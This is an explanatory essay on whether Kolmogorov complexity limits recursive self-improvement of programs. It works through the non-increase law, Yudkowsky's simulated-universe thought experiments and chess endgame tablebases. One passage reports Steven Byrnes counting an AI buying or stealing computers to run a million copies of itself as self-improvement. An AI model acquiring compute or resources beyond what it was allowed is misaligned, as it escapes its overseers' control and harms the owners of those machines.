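# Description length and capability in arguments about self-improving programs

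## Kolmogorov complexity and the argument against self-improvement

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Their work grew into algorithmic information theory, which uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure the information in a single object. One of the field's elementary theorems is that a computation adds almost no complexity to what it starts from.

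Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could write a better AI system, which could write a better one in turn. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in the mid-1960s. Since at least 2008, some critics have argued against the idea using the theorem that a program in a closed system can't write a successor much more complex than itself. They add the premise that a smarter program must be more complex, and conclude that no program can write its own superior. We call this argument the length ceiling. The theorem is sound, but the argument also depends on the added premise, which is not a theorem.

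### Shortest programs

A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. A universal machine can run any program that any other machine can run, once somebody has translated that program into its own code. Alan Turing's abstract machine is the standard model, though LISP or Java on a computer with unlimited memory would serve as well. Fix one universal machine and call it U. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the definition in one line:

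K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here l(p) is the length of the program p in bits, and U(p) = x means that U, running p, prints x and halts. The formula does not include running time, so a program that takes a trillion years to print x counts the same as one of the same length that takes a second.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is x, the program only needs to copy its input, which takes a few bits. If y is unrelated to x, it doesn't make the program any shorter.

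Take a string of a million bits that alternates, 010101 and so on. A program that prints "01" 500,000 times produces it, and the only part of that program that depends on the length of the string is the count, which takes about 19 bits. Now flip a fair coin a million times and write down the results. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k can have a complexity below n−k. That counting argument, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, set out in full, puts the chance of compressing the million flips by more than 20 bits at under one in a million. Nor can the complexity go much above a million, since a program can always carry the string verbatim and print it. (Looks are a poor guide here. The binary digits of π look like coin flips, and a short program prints them forever.)

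K depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant. Someone who has a short Java program for x can get a LISP program for it by writing a Java compiler in LISP and putting it in front of the Java program. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a remark by Kolmogorov that he expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The choice of machine makes no practical difference for a file of several gigabytes, but it matters a lot for a program that its author puts at 300 bits, because an unreasonable machine could have a single built-in instruction that does the whole job.

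### Why complexity barely grows

The theorem behind the length ceiling is the non-increase law. For any computable transformation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant that depends on neither x nor f. The proof is short. Let p be the shortest program for x and q the shortest program for f. Write a fixed routine r that reads q, reads p, runs p to obtain x, applies f to x and prints the result. Then r, q and p, one after another, form a program for f(x) whose length is K(x) + K(f) plus the length of r. The shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than that one.

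(One technicality: the routine has to know where q stops and p starts. Hutter's version of K accordingly admits only programs that mark their own end. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, puts the extra cost at no more than the order of log n bits for a string of n bits.)

Now let a program p₁ run in a closed system, which means that it receives no input and no true randomness after it starts. It prints a successor p₂, which prints p₃, and so on. Applying the law at each generation would add a constant every time, and after a billion generations a billion constants would make a feeble ceiling. But every generation repeats the same operation: run the current program and take what it prints as the next one. A single loop can do them all, and the loop only has to know where to start and when to stop. Hence

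K(pₙ) ≤ K(p₁) + K(n) + c.

Hutter bounds K(n) by log n + 2 log log n, up to a constant, with logarithms to base 2. For n equal to a billion, the bound is about 40 bits, so a billion generations of successors can add at most about five bytes of Kolmogorov complexity, ignoring the constant.

People have dropped the K(n) term when arguing against self-improvement. In June 2008 Matt Mahoney asked on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity, whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney 2008) listed this among the arguments against it: "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity." Another member took the sentence as his starting assumption, and Peter de Blanc replied that it was false. A counterexample is a machine that prints a copy of itself, identical except for a model number, which goes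 up by one with every copy. It has infinitely many descendants, all different, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than model 1. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than model 1. The parent of the first such descendant is no more complex than model 1, so it has printed a machine more complex than itself.

De Blanc was right. The extra bits in the K(n) term come from the number n, which is the only thing model n contains that model 1 lacks. His example also suggests that complexity and capability are different quantities, since model one billion is no better at anything than model 1. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quoted the example, agreed with it and stated the correct theorem, but doubted that any of this mattered to AI.

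Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a later proof by Mahoney that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving sequence grows no faster than log n. A few paragraphs later, Yampolskiy repeats the 2008 sentence without correcting it to allow for logarithmic growth.

### The argument as premises

Mahoney supplied the argument's closed system and its theorem. He wanted agents that improve without an external intelligence test or fitness function. *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008) quotes a September 2008 message in which he required that self-improvement use no external information that was unavailable at the start. He recognized that this requirement excludes machine learning, human education and evolution.

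A Twitter user named Anton (@atroyn) linked Kolmogorov complexity to intelligence in a thread, most of which survives in a rebuttal, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information. Anton argues that a more intelligent program predicts more of the world, so it must express more of the world's complexity and therefore be more complex itself. To improve itself, a program would have to print one more complex than itself, which Anton takes to be a contradiction.

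With the K(n) term restored, the two statements combine into this:

1. A self-improving program is a closed system.
2. In a closed system the complexity of the nth successor exceeds that of the first program by at most K(n) + c.
3. Greater capability requires greater complexity: if a successor is more capable than its predecessor, its Kolmogorov complexity is higher.
4. Therefore no program can begin an endless chain of ever more capable successors.

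The argument is valid, even with de Blanc's correction. Complexity is a whole number of bits, so if every generation had to be more complex than the last, complexity would have risen by at least n−1 bits after n generations. The second premise allows a rise of only about log n, so the chain has to stop. The four-line argument doesn't establish how capable the last program would be, because it doesn't specify how much capability one extra bit can bring.

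The first premise is open to doubt for any machine with a network connection or a camera. The second is a theorem. The third, that greater capability requires greater complexity, is the one that needs testing, and Anton's defence of it relies on an ambiguity about p₁. He treats p₁ as the shortest program that predicts as well as p₁ does. If it is, any better predictor must be at least as long, though not necessarily longer. That is correct, but close to a tautology. A program that people actually write is very unlikely to be the shortest at its level, and the defence doesn't apply to programs that aren't. The rebuttal rejects the premise outright, on the ground that a program can also be complex by being wrong in complicated ways.

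A recent version of the ceiling concerns language models. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) combines the non-increase law, which it credits to Leonid Levin, with its counterpart in Claude Shannon's theory of information, the data-processing inequality. If someone computes Z from Y alone, Z can't carry more information about X than Y does. A model that trains only to match its own output is in the position of Z. The paper concludes, more modestly than Anton, that a self-improving system must contain a process that proposes changes and judges them by some criterion other than resemblance to its current output. A system could meet this requirement without becoming any longer.

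Length has also been used to argue the opposite. John von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing machines at the University of Illinois in 1949. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, his aim was less to show that machines can copy themselves, which even crystals can do, than to find the minimum complexity at which evolution can begin. His posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) describes a critical size below which every automaton builds something simpler than itself and above which automata can build others more complex than themselves. Length is here a minimum that a system must reach, whereas Mahoney and Anton treat it as an upper limit. The two arguments are compatible because by "complication" von Neumann meant "the potentiality to do things", which is much nearer to capability than to Kolmogorov complexity. *Self-Referential Introspection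 in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea of a threshold to AI. It proposes that the critical property is introspection, the capacity of a program to simulate its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluate the result and modify the code accordingly. A classical theorem of Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist, but the paper presents the claim that a system must have this structure to keep improving as a conjecture.

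### Three lengths that share a name

People who argue about the "size" or "complexity" of an AI system may mean any of three quantities, and how plausible the premise about capability looks depends on which one they mean.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can compute it in general. If one could, a second program of a few thousand bits could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That second program would then be a description of the string only a few thousand bits long, which is a contradiction. Compressing a string does give an upper bound on its complexity, which is the length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor. For a program, one can measure the complexity of either its text or its behaviour. The two can differ because comments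 in the source code add to the text without changing what the program does. The length ceiling covers both, because a short routine can rebuild the text from its shortest description and then run it.

Stored size is the space a program takes up on a disk, together with its tables, data or trained weights. It can be far larger than the program's Kolmogorov complexity. A file with the first billion decimal digits of π fills about 3.3 billion bits, but a short program plus some 40 bits for the count can regenerate it. Similarly, if a training run is fully determined by its code, data and random seed, the complexity of the finished weights is at most the combined complexity of those three. The difference between the weights' stored size and their complexity may be vast or zero, depending on how much data went in. Mahoney's 2008 list includes an example from biology, in which about 10⁷ bits of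 genetic information produce a brain that can learn 10⁹ bits of knowledge and stores them in 10¹⁵ synapses. His figures are rough, and the knowledge comes from outside, but the example illustrates how widely measures of a mind's size can differ depending on what is counted.

Code length measures how well a model predicts other data. A model that gives the data x a probability P(x) can encode x in about −log P(x) bits, so likely data get short codes. Bédard gives the example of a race between eight horses, with winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for the first four and 1/64 for each of the others. Recording the winner would take 3 bits with labels of equal length, but takes an average of 2 bits with codes that fit the odds. A better predictor gives a shorter average code length.

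Anton's phrase about expressing more of the world's complexity runs code length and Kolmogorov complexity together. A better predictor shortens the code for the data, and whether the predictor itself must grow is a separate question. Hutter gives the inequality that connects them:

K(x) ≤ −log P(x) + K(P), up to a constant.

Suppose x is the outcome of the million coin flips from before. A program that predicts every flip with certainty has a code length of zero, so K(P) must be about a million bits, and the program in effect has to contain the flips. For tasks like this, which amount to recalling arbitrary facts, the premise that greater capability requires greater complexity is true, and a theorem by Shane Legg extends the point to predictors of computable sequences. If x is instead a million digits of π, the left-hand side is close to zero, so the inequality sets almost no lower bound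 on the length of a perfect predictor. The premise therefore can't be called true or false of "intelligence" in general until someone specifies how much of the task consists of facts that no short program generates.

### Capability needs a clock

Capability is how well a program does a stated task within a stated amount of time per answer. The definition must include the task because a program may get better at chess and worse at poker. The time limit needs more justification because much of the argument depends on it.

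If running time is ignored, no successor can count as an improvement. If p₁ prints p₂, then a program only slightly longer than p₁ can run p₁ to get p₂, then run p₂ on any question. Given unlimited time, it answers everything that p₂ answers. Mahoney listed as a separate argument a version of this, that an agent that could reliably produce a more intelligent agent would already be that smart. Yampolskiy turns it into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. This is correct if time doesn't matter. But in the same sense, a three-line program that tries every possible divisor can break the encryption that protects a bank, although for a 2,048-bit number it may need around 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions, far too many to carry out.

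Speed can be ignored when asking what a machine could eventually learn, but ignoring it when asking whether a successor does a job better makes the answer "no" before anyone has examined a case. One could object that a faster program is only faster. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) deliberately separates speed from ultimate capability, since a difference in speed between computers that can simulate each other implies no difference in what they can ultimately do. Yet he also calculates that ten years of Moore's law would make a human-level program a thousand times faster, enough to read an average book in one second, and he admits that it's hard not to think of such a mind as strictly more powerful than a human one.

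Mahoney's formal definition, as Yampolskiy reports it, also depends on running time. A program Q improves on a program P only if, at some time t, Q's output scores higher on the goal than P's output at the same t. Mahoney also announced that he had written a "rather trivial" program that improves itself in this sense. If it does, it begins an endless sequence of improvements in which the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Since complexity is measured in whole bits, most of those improvements can't have added any. So under his definition, a program can improve without becoming more complex. The example proves little about intelligence, because the definition allows trivial goals such as printing ever larger numbers.

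The definition counts the time taken to produce each answer, but not the time taken to make the program, whether by search, by training or by a predecessor's work, which can be enormous. Levin's own variant of complexity accounts for that time by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A program that looks like a counterexample to the length ceiling may therefore have used extra computation in place of extra bits, or have received the missing bits from outside, and we can't tell which from its length alone.

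## A simulated universe from a few hundred bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, presented two thought experiments in *Complexity and Intelligence*, his 2008 essay against the length ceiling. Both take the exchange of computation for bits to its extreme, giving a short program unlimited time and memory to produce something far more impressive than its length would suggest.

The smaller experiment is a tournament. A program simulates a biology with its own genes, breeds 10⁴⁴ organisms (one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth), makes them compete, and prints the highest scorer after a fixed number of generations. The organisms would visibly grow more intricate from round to round, yet the winner is no more complex than the tournament's code, because that code prints it. Any of the losers can be specified by the same code plus a serial number of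 about 146 bits that gives its place in the order of birth. A few million random changes to the genes would add millions of bits of complexity, since an exact description would have to list them, but they would hardly improve the organisms.

The larger experiment starts from a program of about 400 bits that contains the laws of a simulated physics. Life appears on some planet, evolves intelligence and spreads between galaxies. This takes so many years that Yudkowsky gives the number in up-arrows, a notation for numbers too large to write with ordinary exponents. The program then flashes a message across the simulated sky with a problem, instructions for replying, and a threat to destroy the universe if the answer is wrong. In Kolmogorov's sense, the civilization that reads the message contains about 400 bits, including everything it has ever learned. Yudkowsky traces its mathematical ability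 back to the first minds that noticed which ways of reasoning worked, to the natural selection that produced those minds, and then to the simulated physics, with no outside input at any stage.

Nobody has written such a program, and the 400-bit figure is a guess. Yudkowsky puts our own universe at about 500 bits, assuming that its laws fit on a sheet of paper and that every quantum branch is real. If only one branch is real, selected at random, each random outcome adds to the total, and a complicated initial state would add more. The argument would still hold at a million bits, as long as some less capable mind is more complex than that.

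### The non-sequitur

Why would anyone think that complexity brings intelligence, when random noise has the most complexity of all? The best reason Yudkowsky can find comes from the halting problem, the task of telling whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs. Suppose, though, that a program S gets it right for every program up to N bits long. Write a program D that contains the shortest version of S, runs it on D's own code and then does the opposite of whatever S predicts. S is wrong about D, so D must be longer than N bits. But D is only S plus a fixed routine of c bits, so

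K(S) + c > N.

A solver that handles everything up to N bits therefore needs a complexity of nearly N. The ceiling argument then infers that a program can solve more problems by becoming more complex, which Yudkowsky calls a non-sequitur. The theorem shows only that the solver's ability requires complexity. Similarly, a ship carrying 10,000 tonnes of cargo must weigh more than 10,000 tonnes when loaded, but pumping in seawater adds weight without adding cargo.

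So the theorem gives an upper bound on ability. Yudkowsky expected real programs to fall far short of it. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for all machines up to 50 states. (The states are the rows of the machine's instruction table, so their number roughly measures its length.) He was wrong, as a reader pointed out in a comment that the essay now refers to. Among the programs of at most N bits that halt, one runs longest. A solver that contains this program can run it, count the steps, and give any other program of at most N bits the same number of steps. Any program still running after that will never stop. This solver is only a constant longer than N bits. The guarantee is weaker for Turing machines measured in states, but it's still enough for a 500-state machine to handle all the 100-state ones.

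The argument is still a non sequitur after the correction, but the correction shows that the right extra bits can add ability. No general procedure can find those bits, because a procedure that found the longest-running program for every N would solve the halting problem.

Random bits are almost never the ones a program needs. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that absorbs a large number of them, which makes it more complex but teaches it no mathematics. Leonid Levin's *Forbidden Information* gives the formal version, that neither computation nor randomness can be expected to create mutual information between objects that started out independent. The mutual information of two objects is the number of bits saved by describing them together, K(a) + K(b) − K(a,b). *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a related result about prediction.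 It compares predictors with Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal that considers all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Up to a constant, a predictor can beat Solomonoff induction only by as much as the predictor's own code contains extra information about the data. An infinite supply of random bits would make a predictor infinitely long but give it next to no advantage.

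Some tasks do require long programs. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), proved that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. This is the best theorem Anton could cite. But a tiny predictor can learn some sequences at any level of complexity. For example, a program that always predicts 0 can learn a sequence that begins with a billion random bits and continues with zeros forever.

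Legg also describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, then predicts with the first one, in a fixed order, that reproduces the sequence so far. By the hundredth symbol, this may take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Only sequences that are even slower to compute need a long predictor.

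### Busy Beaver and the limit on closed systems

Yudkowsky concedes that a self-improving mind without senses has a limit, and he uses the Busy Beaver function to say where it lies. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps that any halting n-state Turing machine takes on a blank tape. BB(4) is 107, but *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* (Aaronson 2021) puts BB(6) above 7.4 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴. The function grows faster than every computable function, and computing any function that grows as fast would solve the halting problem.

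Yudkowsky grants that the isolated mind shouldn't be able to solve BB(100). He guesses that humanity, with infinite time and space, would never agree on a value beyond BB(15) or perhaps BB(20), since fewer than 100 states are enough to encode a civilization as powerful as ours. Even BB(15) looks ambitious, because knowing it would in principle let someone settle an open conjecture about powers of two written in base 3. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) constructs a 15-state machine that halts only if the conjecture is false, so running the machine for BB(15) steps would show whether the conjecture is true.

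Senses wouldn't lift this limit. A light in the sky might flash the answers to halting problems, but Yudkowsky points out that a mind without that ability already couldn't tell that the answers were true. Its makers would have to build it with faith in the light, and the light would have to deserve it. Levin's Independence Postulate, which nobody can prove, rules out such lights. As *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) explains it, a sequence that is easy to define in mathematics but has no short program can't have a short physical address either. A long stretch of answers to the halting problem is a sequence of this kind. So the concession costs Yudkowsky little: people with telescopes face the same limit as a program in a box. (All this assumes unlimited computing power. A slower mind can learn plenty of mathematics from outside, because it can check a proof that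 it would never have had time to find.)

### Flawed predictors and shortest ones

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* treats a predictor as a function from observations to predictions. An ideal reasoner takes few bits to specify, because a prior such as Solomonoff's fixes all its predictions, though a real program would also need a way to approximate them. A full description of a flawed reasoner also has to include its particular errors.

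One reader gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them, while a better one computes a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. At 32 bits a number, with two coordinates for each position, the measured positions take 6,400 bits and the parabola's five numbers take 160. Most of the position data may be compressible, since the points lie near a parabola. But if the last eight bits of each coordinate are random measurement error, no compression can remove those roughly 1,600 bits, which only make the predictions worse.

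Other readers thought this missed Anton's point. They read him charitably, as speaking only of a p₁ that is already the shortest program with its level of prediction error. Let L(x) be the length of the shortest program whose prediction error is at most x. L(x) never decreases as x gets smaller, and a sufficiently better predictor may have to be longer than anything p₁ can print.

A seed AI written by people almost certainly wouldn't be the shortest program with its capabilities, though. If it were ten million bits long and a one-million-bit program could match it, its successors could use the other nine million bits to become more capable before the theorem limited them. No general method could certify that a seed was already as short as possible, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

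Even a program that really was the shortest might improve itself before it answers. L(x) doesn't measure what happens between the start of a run and the final prediction, so a short program could spend a billion years building better and better predictors and then use the last one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He notes that its source code is almost the same whether it plays one game or 10²⁰. If each answer must arrive within a time limit, the charitable reading no longer leads to a contradiction. A better predictor may then have to be longer, but under the non-increase law a short, slow program can still print a long, fast one.

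### The price of finding an answer

Describing a whole universe can take fewer bits than describing one of its parts. A program that outputs only Earth has to contain the laws of physics and also directions for finding Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that the directions would take about as many bits as a list of the positions of Earth's atoms, because there are so many quantum branches to choose from. By the same reasoning, one mind in his simulated civilization can be vastly more complex than the civilization it belongs to. The person who typed in the 400 bits is also more complex than the whole universe generated from them. If the civilization is nevertheless more powerful than that person, greater capability doesn't require greater complexity.

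However, a simulation that contains the right answer is useless if the directions to the answer are as long as the answer. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives an extreme example. A very short program can print the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string, which contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe. But that record, read as a binary number, is its own place in the list of numbers, so giving its place means writing out the record. Hutter therefore judges a theory by its own length plus the length of the directions to the observer. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about the Library of Babel, Borges's library of all possible 410-page books, but note that if the librarians put *Hamlet* on an altar, a visitor needs only a short instruction to find it.

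Yudkowsky's programs include instructions for finding their output. The tournament program selects the organism with the highest score, and the universe program takes whatever answer the civilization sends back in the requested format. Neither instruction gets longer as the simulation grows, but both add to the length of their programs. The universe program would need code to compose a message that unknown creatures could read, and to recognize their reply in the raw state of its simulated physics. That code would come on top of the 400 bits, and nobody knows how long it would be.

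The other objection is that a box like this does nothing. A program that runs all possible programs side by side contains every mind that a computer can host, but it has almost no effect on the world. Capability means doing a stated task in a stated time, so running a mind somewhere inside the program doesn't count. Yudkowsky's universe has a channel for questions and answers, but it fails the time requirement because a reply would take an up-arrow number of years. His case therefore refutes the link between capability and complexity only if time is unlimited. The non-increase law also ignores time limits, so anyone who defends the length ceiling by objecting to the wait must give up that law too.

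### What no successor can deduce

The simulated civilization might prove theorems far beyond ours, but it couldn't name the capital of France. Byrnes, in his reply to Anton, takes this to be what the length argument gets right. If you flip a coin and hide it from him, he doesn't know how it landed, and he can't build a more intelligent successor that knows. Facts about the world that nobody could predict have to come from observation.

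He denies that people who expect recursive self-improvement overlook this. They expect an AI to make better use of what is already within its reach, and he lists three things that go unused. The first is inference, since an AI that knows the axioms of mathematics hasn't necessarily proved all the theorems. The second is data, since no AI at the time he wrote had watched the 100,000 years of video on YouTube. The third is plans, since an early human-level AI is unlikely to be doing every remote job in the world while also starting many new projects.

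Only the unused inferences directly answer the length ceiling, because a closed system can draw them. Watching YouTube brings in new bits, which contradicts the premise that a self-improving program is closed. The unused plans mostly involve hardware. Byrnes counts buying or stealing enough computers to run a million cooperating copies of an AI as self-improvement by that AI. Describing a million identical copies takes only about 20 bits more than describing one.

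## Chess endgame tables and the trade between length and time

Nobody could wait for an answer from Yudkowsky's simulated universe, but in the smaller case of chess endgames, people have written the short program, waited for it to finish and kept the output. An endgame tablebase is a set of files that lists every legal chess position with a given small number of pieces, kings included, and the result of perfect play from each. Most tablebases also give a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. A player with the files needs no skill, because he can look up the position after each of his legal moves and play the move with the best entry.

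The program that makes the endgame tables contains the rules of chess and a way to apply them. It takes no games, advice or random numbers from outside, so it's a closed system.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Chess programs usually search forwards from the position on the board, which can be hopeless in an endgame. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, published by revoof on the chess server Lichess, mentions a seven-piece position in which Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves (one player's turn each) before White makes a winning capture. Even with only two legal moves per turn, a plain search to that depth would have to follow about 10³¹¹ lines of play.

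Tablebase generators avoid this by retrograde analysis, which starts from the end of the game and settles each position only once. Muller (2006), in *A Simple EGTB Generator*, prints the C code of a generator for endings with three to five pieces and no pawns. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. Give every arrangement of the pieces a number, using six bits for the square of each piece, and reserve a byte of memory for it.
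2. Find every position in which Black is in checkmate, and mark it as lost for Black.
3. From each newly marked position, take back one White move in every possible way. White wins from all the positions this reaches, because White needs only one good move.
4. From each of those wins, take back one Black move in every possible way. The results are only candidates, since Black may have had something better. Try all of Black's legal moves from each candidate, and mark it as lost only if every one of them leads to a win for White.
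5. Go back to step 3 with the positions just marked, and stop when a round marks none.

The round in which the program marks a position gives its distance from mate. A second run with the colours swapped finds Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen, and Black has only a king. Black is in checkmate with his king on b8 and the queen on b7, or with his king on d8 and the queen on d7. Move the queen back to h7 in either case, and White has a mate in one. Black's king could have come from c8 in both cases. From c8, his only legal moves are to b8 and d8, and both lose, so that position is lost too. Move White's king back from c6 to c5, and White has a mate in two.

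A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program also needs the results for the smaller endings. Muller's generator computes these in the same array. For endings with pawns, a generator also needs the tables for the endings that promotion can produce.

### A short program and eighteen terabytes

Muller's article, which contains the program's source code and explanations of it, is about 21,500 characters long, or 172,000 bits at eight bits per character. For the endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight, the program reserves 2²⁸ bytes, about 2.1 billion bits, and fills them in a few minutes. This output is about 12,500 times as long as the article.

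Seven-piece tables took far more work than smaller ones. Vladimir Makhnychev and Victor Zakharov of Moscow State University built the first nearly complete set in 2012 on the university's Lomonosov supercomputer. Chessdom's *7 men tablebases* gives the running time as six months and the size as 140 terabytes, though revoof gives the size as 100 terabytes. The set leaves out endings with six pieces against a lone king, where the result is rarely in doubt. Zakharov reports in *On Solving the Problem of 7-Piece Chess Endgames* that the longest forced mate in the set takes 549 moves.

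Bojun Guo completed the second set, called Syzygy, in 2018, using a generator by Ronald de Man. The run took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. By revoof's count there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions, and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes, about 0.35 bits per position. Part of the reason they are smaller than the Lomonosov tables is probably that they record the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which is often much shorter than the distance to mate.

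De Man's generator is longer than Muller's, since it also handles pawns, compression and several variants of chess. Allow it a full megabyte, or 8 million bits. The tables come to about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, 18 million times as much. Call the generator G, including the instruction to do seven pieces, and call the finished tables T. G prints T without any input, so by the non-increase law

K(T) ≤ K(G) + a constant.

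With the megabyte allowance, the Kolmogorov complexity of the tables is at most about 8 million bits, plus the constant. De Man's compressed tables are much larger because they must also let a chess engine read any single entry quickly. Like the tables, the weights of AlphaZero are the product of a short program and a long computation.

Reading an entry takes very little work. Lichess' *Op1* describes the server that Lichess runs for some newer eight-piece tables. The server guesses which side is winning and converts the position into an index number. It then uses a binary search in the table's header to find the compressed block that holds the entry, reads the block, and decompresses it only as far as the entry. If the guess was wrong, it tries again with the colours reversed. The whole lookup takes a handful of disk reads, each lasting a small fraction of a second. With the Syzygy win-draw-loss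 tables on a solid-state drive, an engine can consult them at every depth of its search "without much slowdown", according to the Chess Programming Wiki. A player who had only the generator would have to run it for five months before making a first move.

### Eight pieces

De Man (syzygy1) notes in *tb* that his generator needs the tables for smaller endings before it can build larger ones. The six-piece tables help to build the seven-piece tables, which help to build the eight-piece tables. This is a real chain of successors, each of which plays perfectly in more positions than its predecessor. The K(n) term allows about five extra bits, since n can't exceed 32, the number of pieces at the start of a game. The theorem doesn't rule out continuing the chain to a complete solution of chess.

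(The actual chain wasn't quite closed. Halfway through the seven-piece run de Man rewrote part of the generator to make it faster, and the longest endings needed a wider number format than the six-piece tables had used.)

Computation stops the chain much sooner. *7-men Syzygy attempt* (cdani, Modern Times and noobpwnftw, 2018) discusses the position counts given below for five to seven pieces. The storage estimate for eight pieces is from de Man, who posts as "syzygy" in the February 2026 forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia and syzygy, 2026).

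| Pieces | Legal positions | Size of Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 0.94 GB (all endings up to five pieces) |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 150 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1,000 to 2,000 TB (estimate) |

So far there is only a partial eight-piece set, which Marc Bourzutschky generated and Niklas Fiekas helped put online. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. The restriction makes the job manageable because captures lead to seven-piece endings, for which tables exist, and every other move leads to another position in the set. Without the restriction, the program would have to finish all the pawnless endings first, then those with one pawn, and so on up to six. By Lichess's count, the ending of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn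 depends on 175 eight-piece endings that promotions can produce.

The partial set has about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions, or 1.3% of the total, but it covers roughly half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach. Neither Bourzutschky, in the United States, nor Fiekas, in Europe, had a fibre connection at home, so they sent the 63 tebibytes across the Atlantic on three hard drives. The upload to the server then took two weeks. The program that made the tables was presumably small enough to email, but someone in Europe would have had to run it to produce the tables again.

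Lichess doesn't expect the full set of eight-piece tables any time soon. De Man first estimated that generating the largest pawnless tables would need 37.2 terabytes of memory, at one byte per position. He later corrected this to 2.32 terabytes, because an algorithm by Wu and Beal apparently needs only one bit per position, and for only one side to move. Muller suggested in the same thread that a generator could keep a few slices of the table in memory and the rest on disk, which would be slower but much cheaper. Nobody in the discussion worried about the length of the program. De Man guesses that somebody will eventually generate all the eight-piece tables, but he is less sure about nine.

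### Length under a time limit

L(x), the shortest program length for a given prediction error in the discussion of Anton's argument, had no clock. With one, it becomes length under a time limit:

L(c, t) = min { l(p) : p reaches capability c using at most t steps per answer }

Here c is a level of capability, unlike the constant c in the earlier inequalities, and l(p) includes the program's data files. The steps are those of a computer that can jump to any memory address, because a Turing machine would have to move along its tape to reach the right entry. The program also starts afresh for every answer, because if it could keep its tables after the first answer, it would become the program with tables.

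L(c, t) can't rise as t grows. A program that answers within a thousand steps also answers within a million, so raising t keeps every program that already qualified and may admit shorter ones. Raising c has the opposite effect, because it can only disqualify programs.

For the worked example, let c be perfect play in a given ending, and ignore the short routine that reads the tables:

| Task | Time per answer | L(c, t) is at most about |
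|---|---|---|
| King and two bishops against king and knight | one lookup | 2.1 billion bits |
| The same | a few minutes | 172,000 bits |
| All seven-piece endings | a few lookups | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| The same | five months on two servers | 8 million bits |

The tables are much longer than the program that generates them, but they give answers faster. A plain forward search might be slightly shorter than the generator, but it would have to follow 10³¹¹ lines of play.

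All four lengths are upper bounds. The first is certainly too high, because Muller's array is uncompressed and de Man stores every ending with up to five pieces in less than four times the space. There may be programs in between that nobody has written. A stronger compressor would shorten the tables but slow the lookup, and a set of rules might replace large parts of them. For king and queen against king, a few rules that fit on a page will force mate, so the curve is nearly flat at that level of capability.

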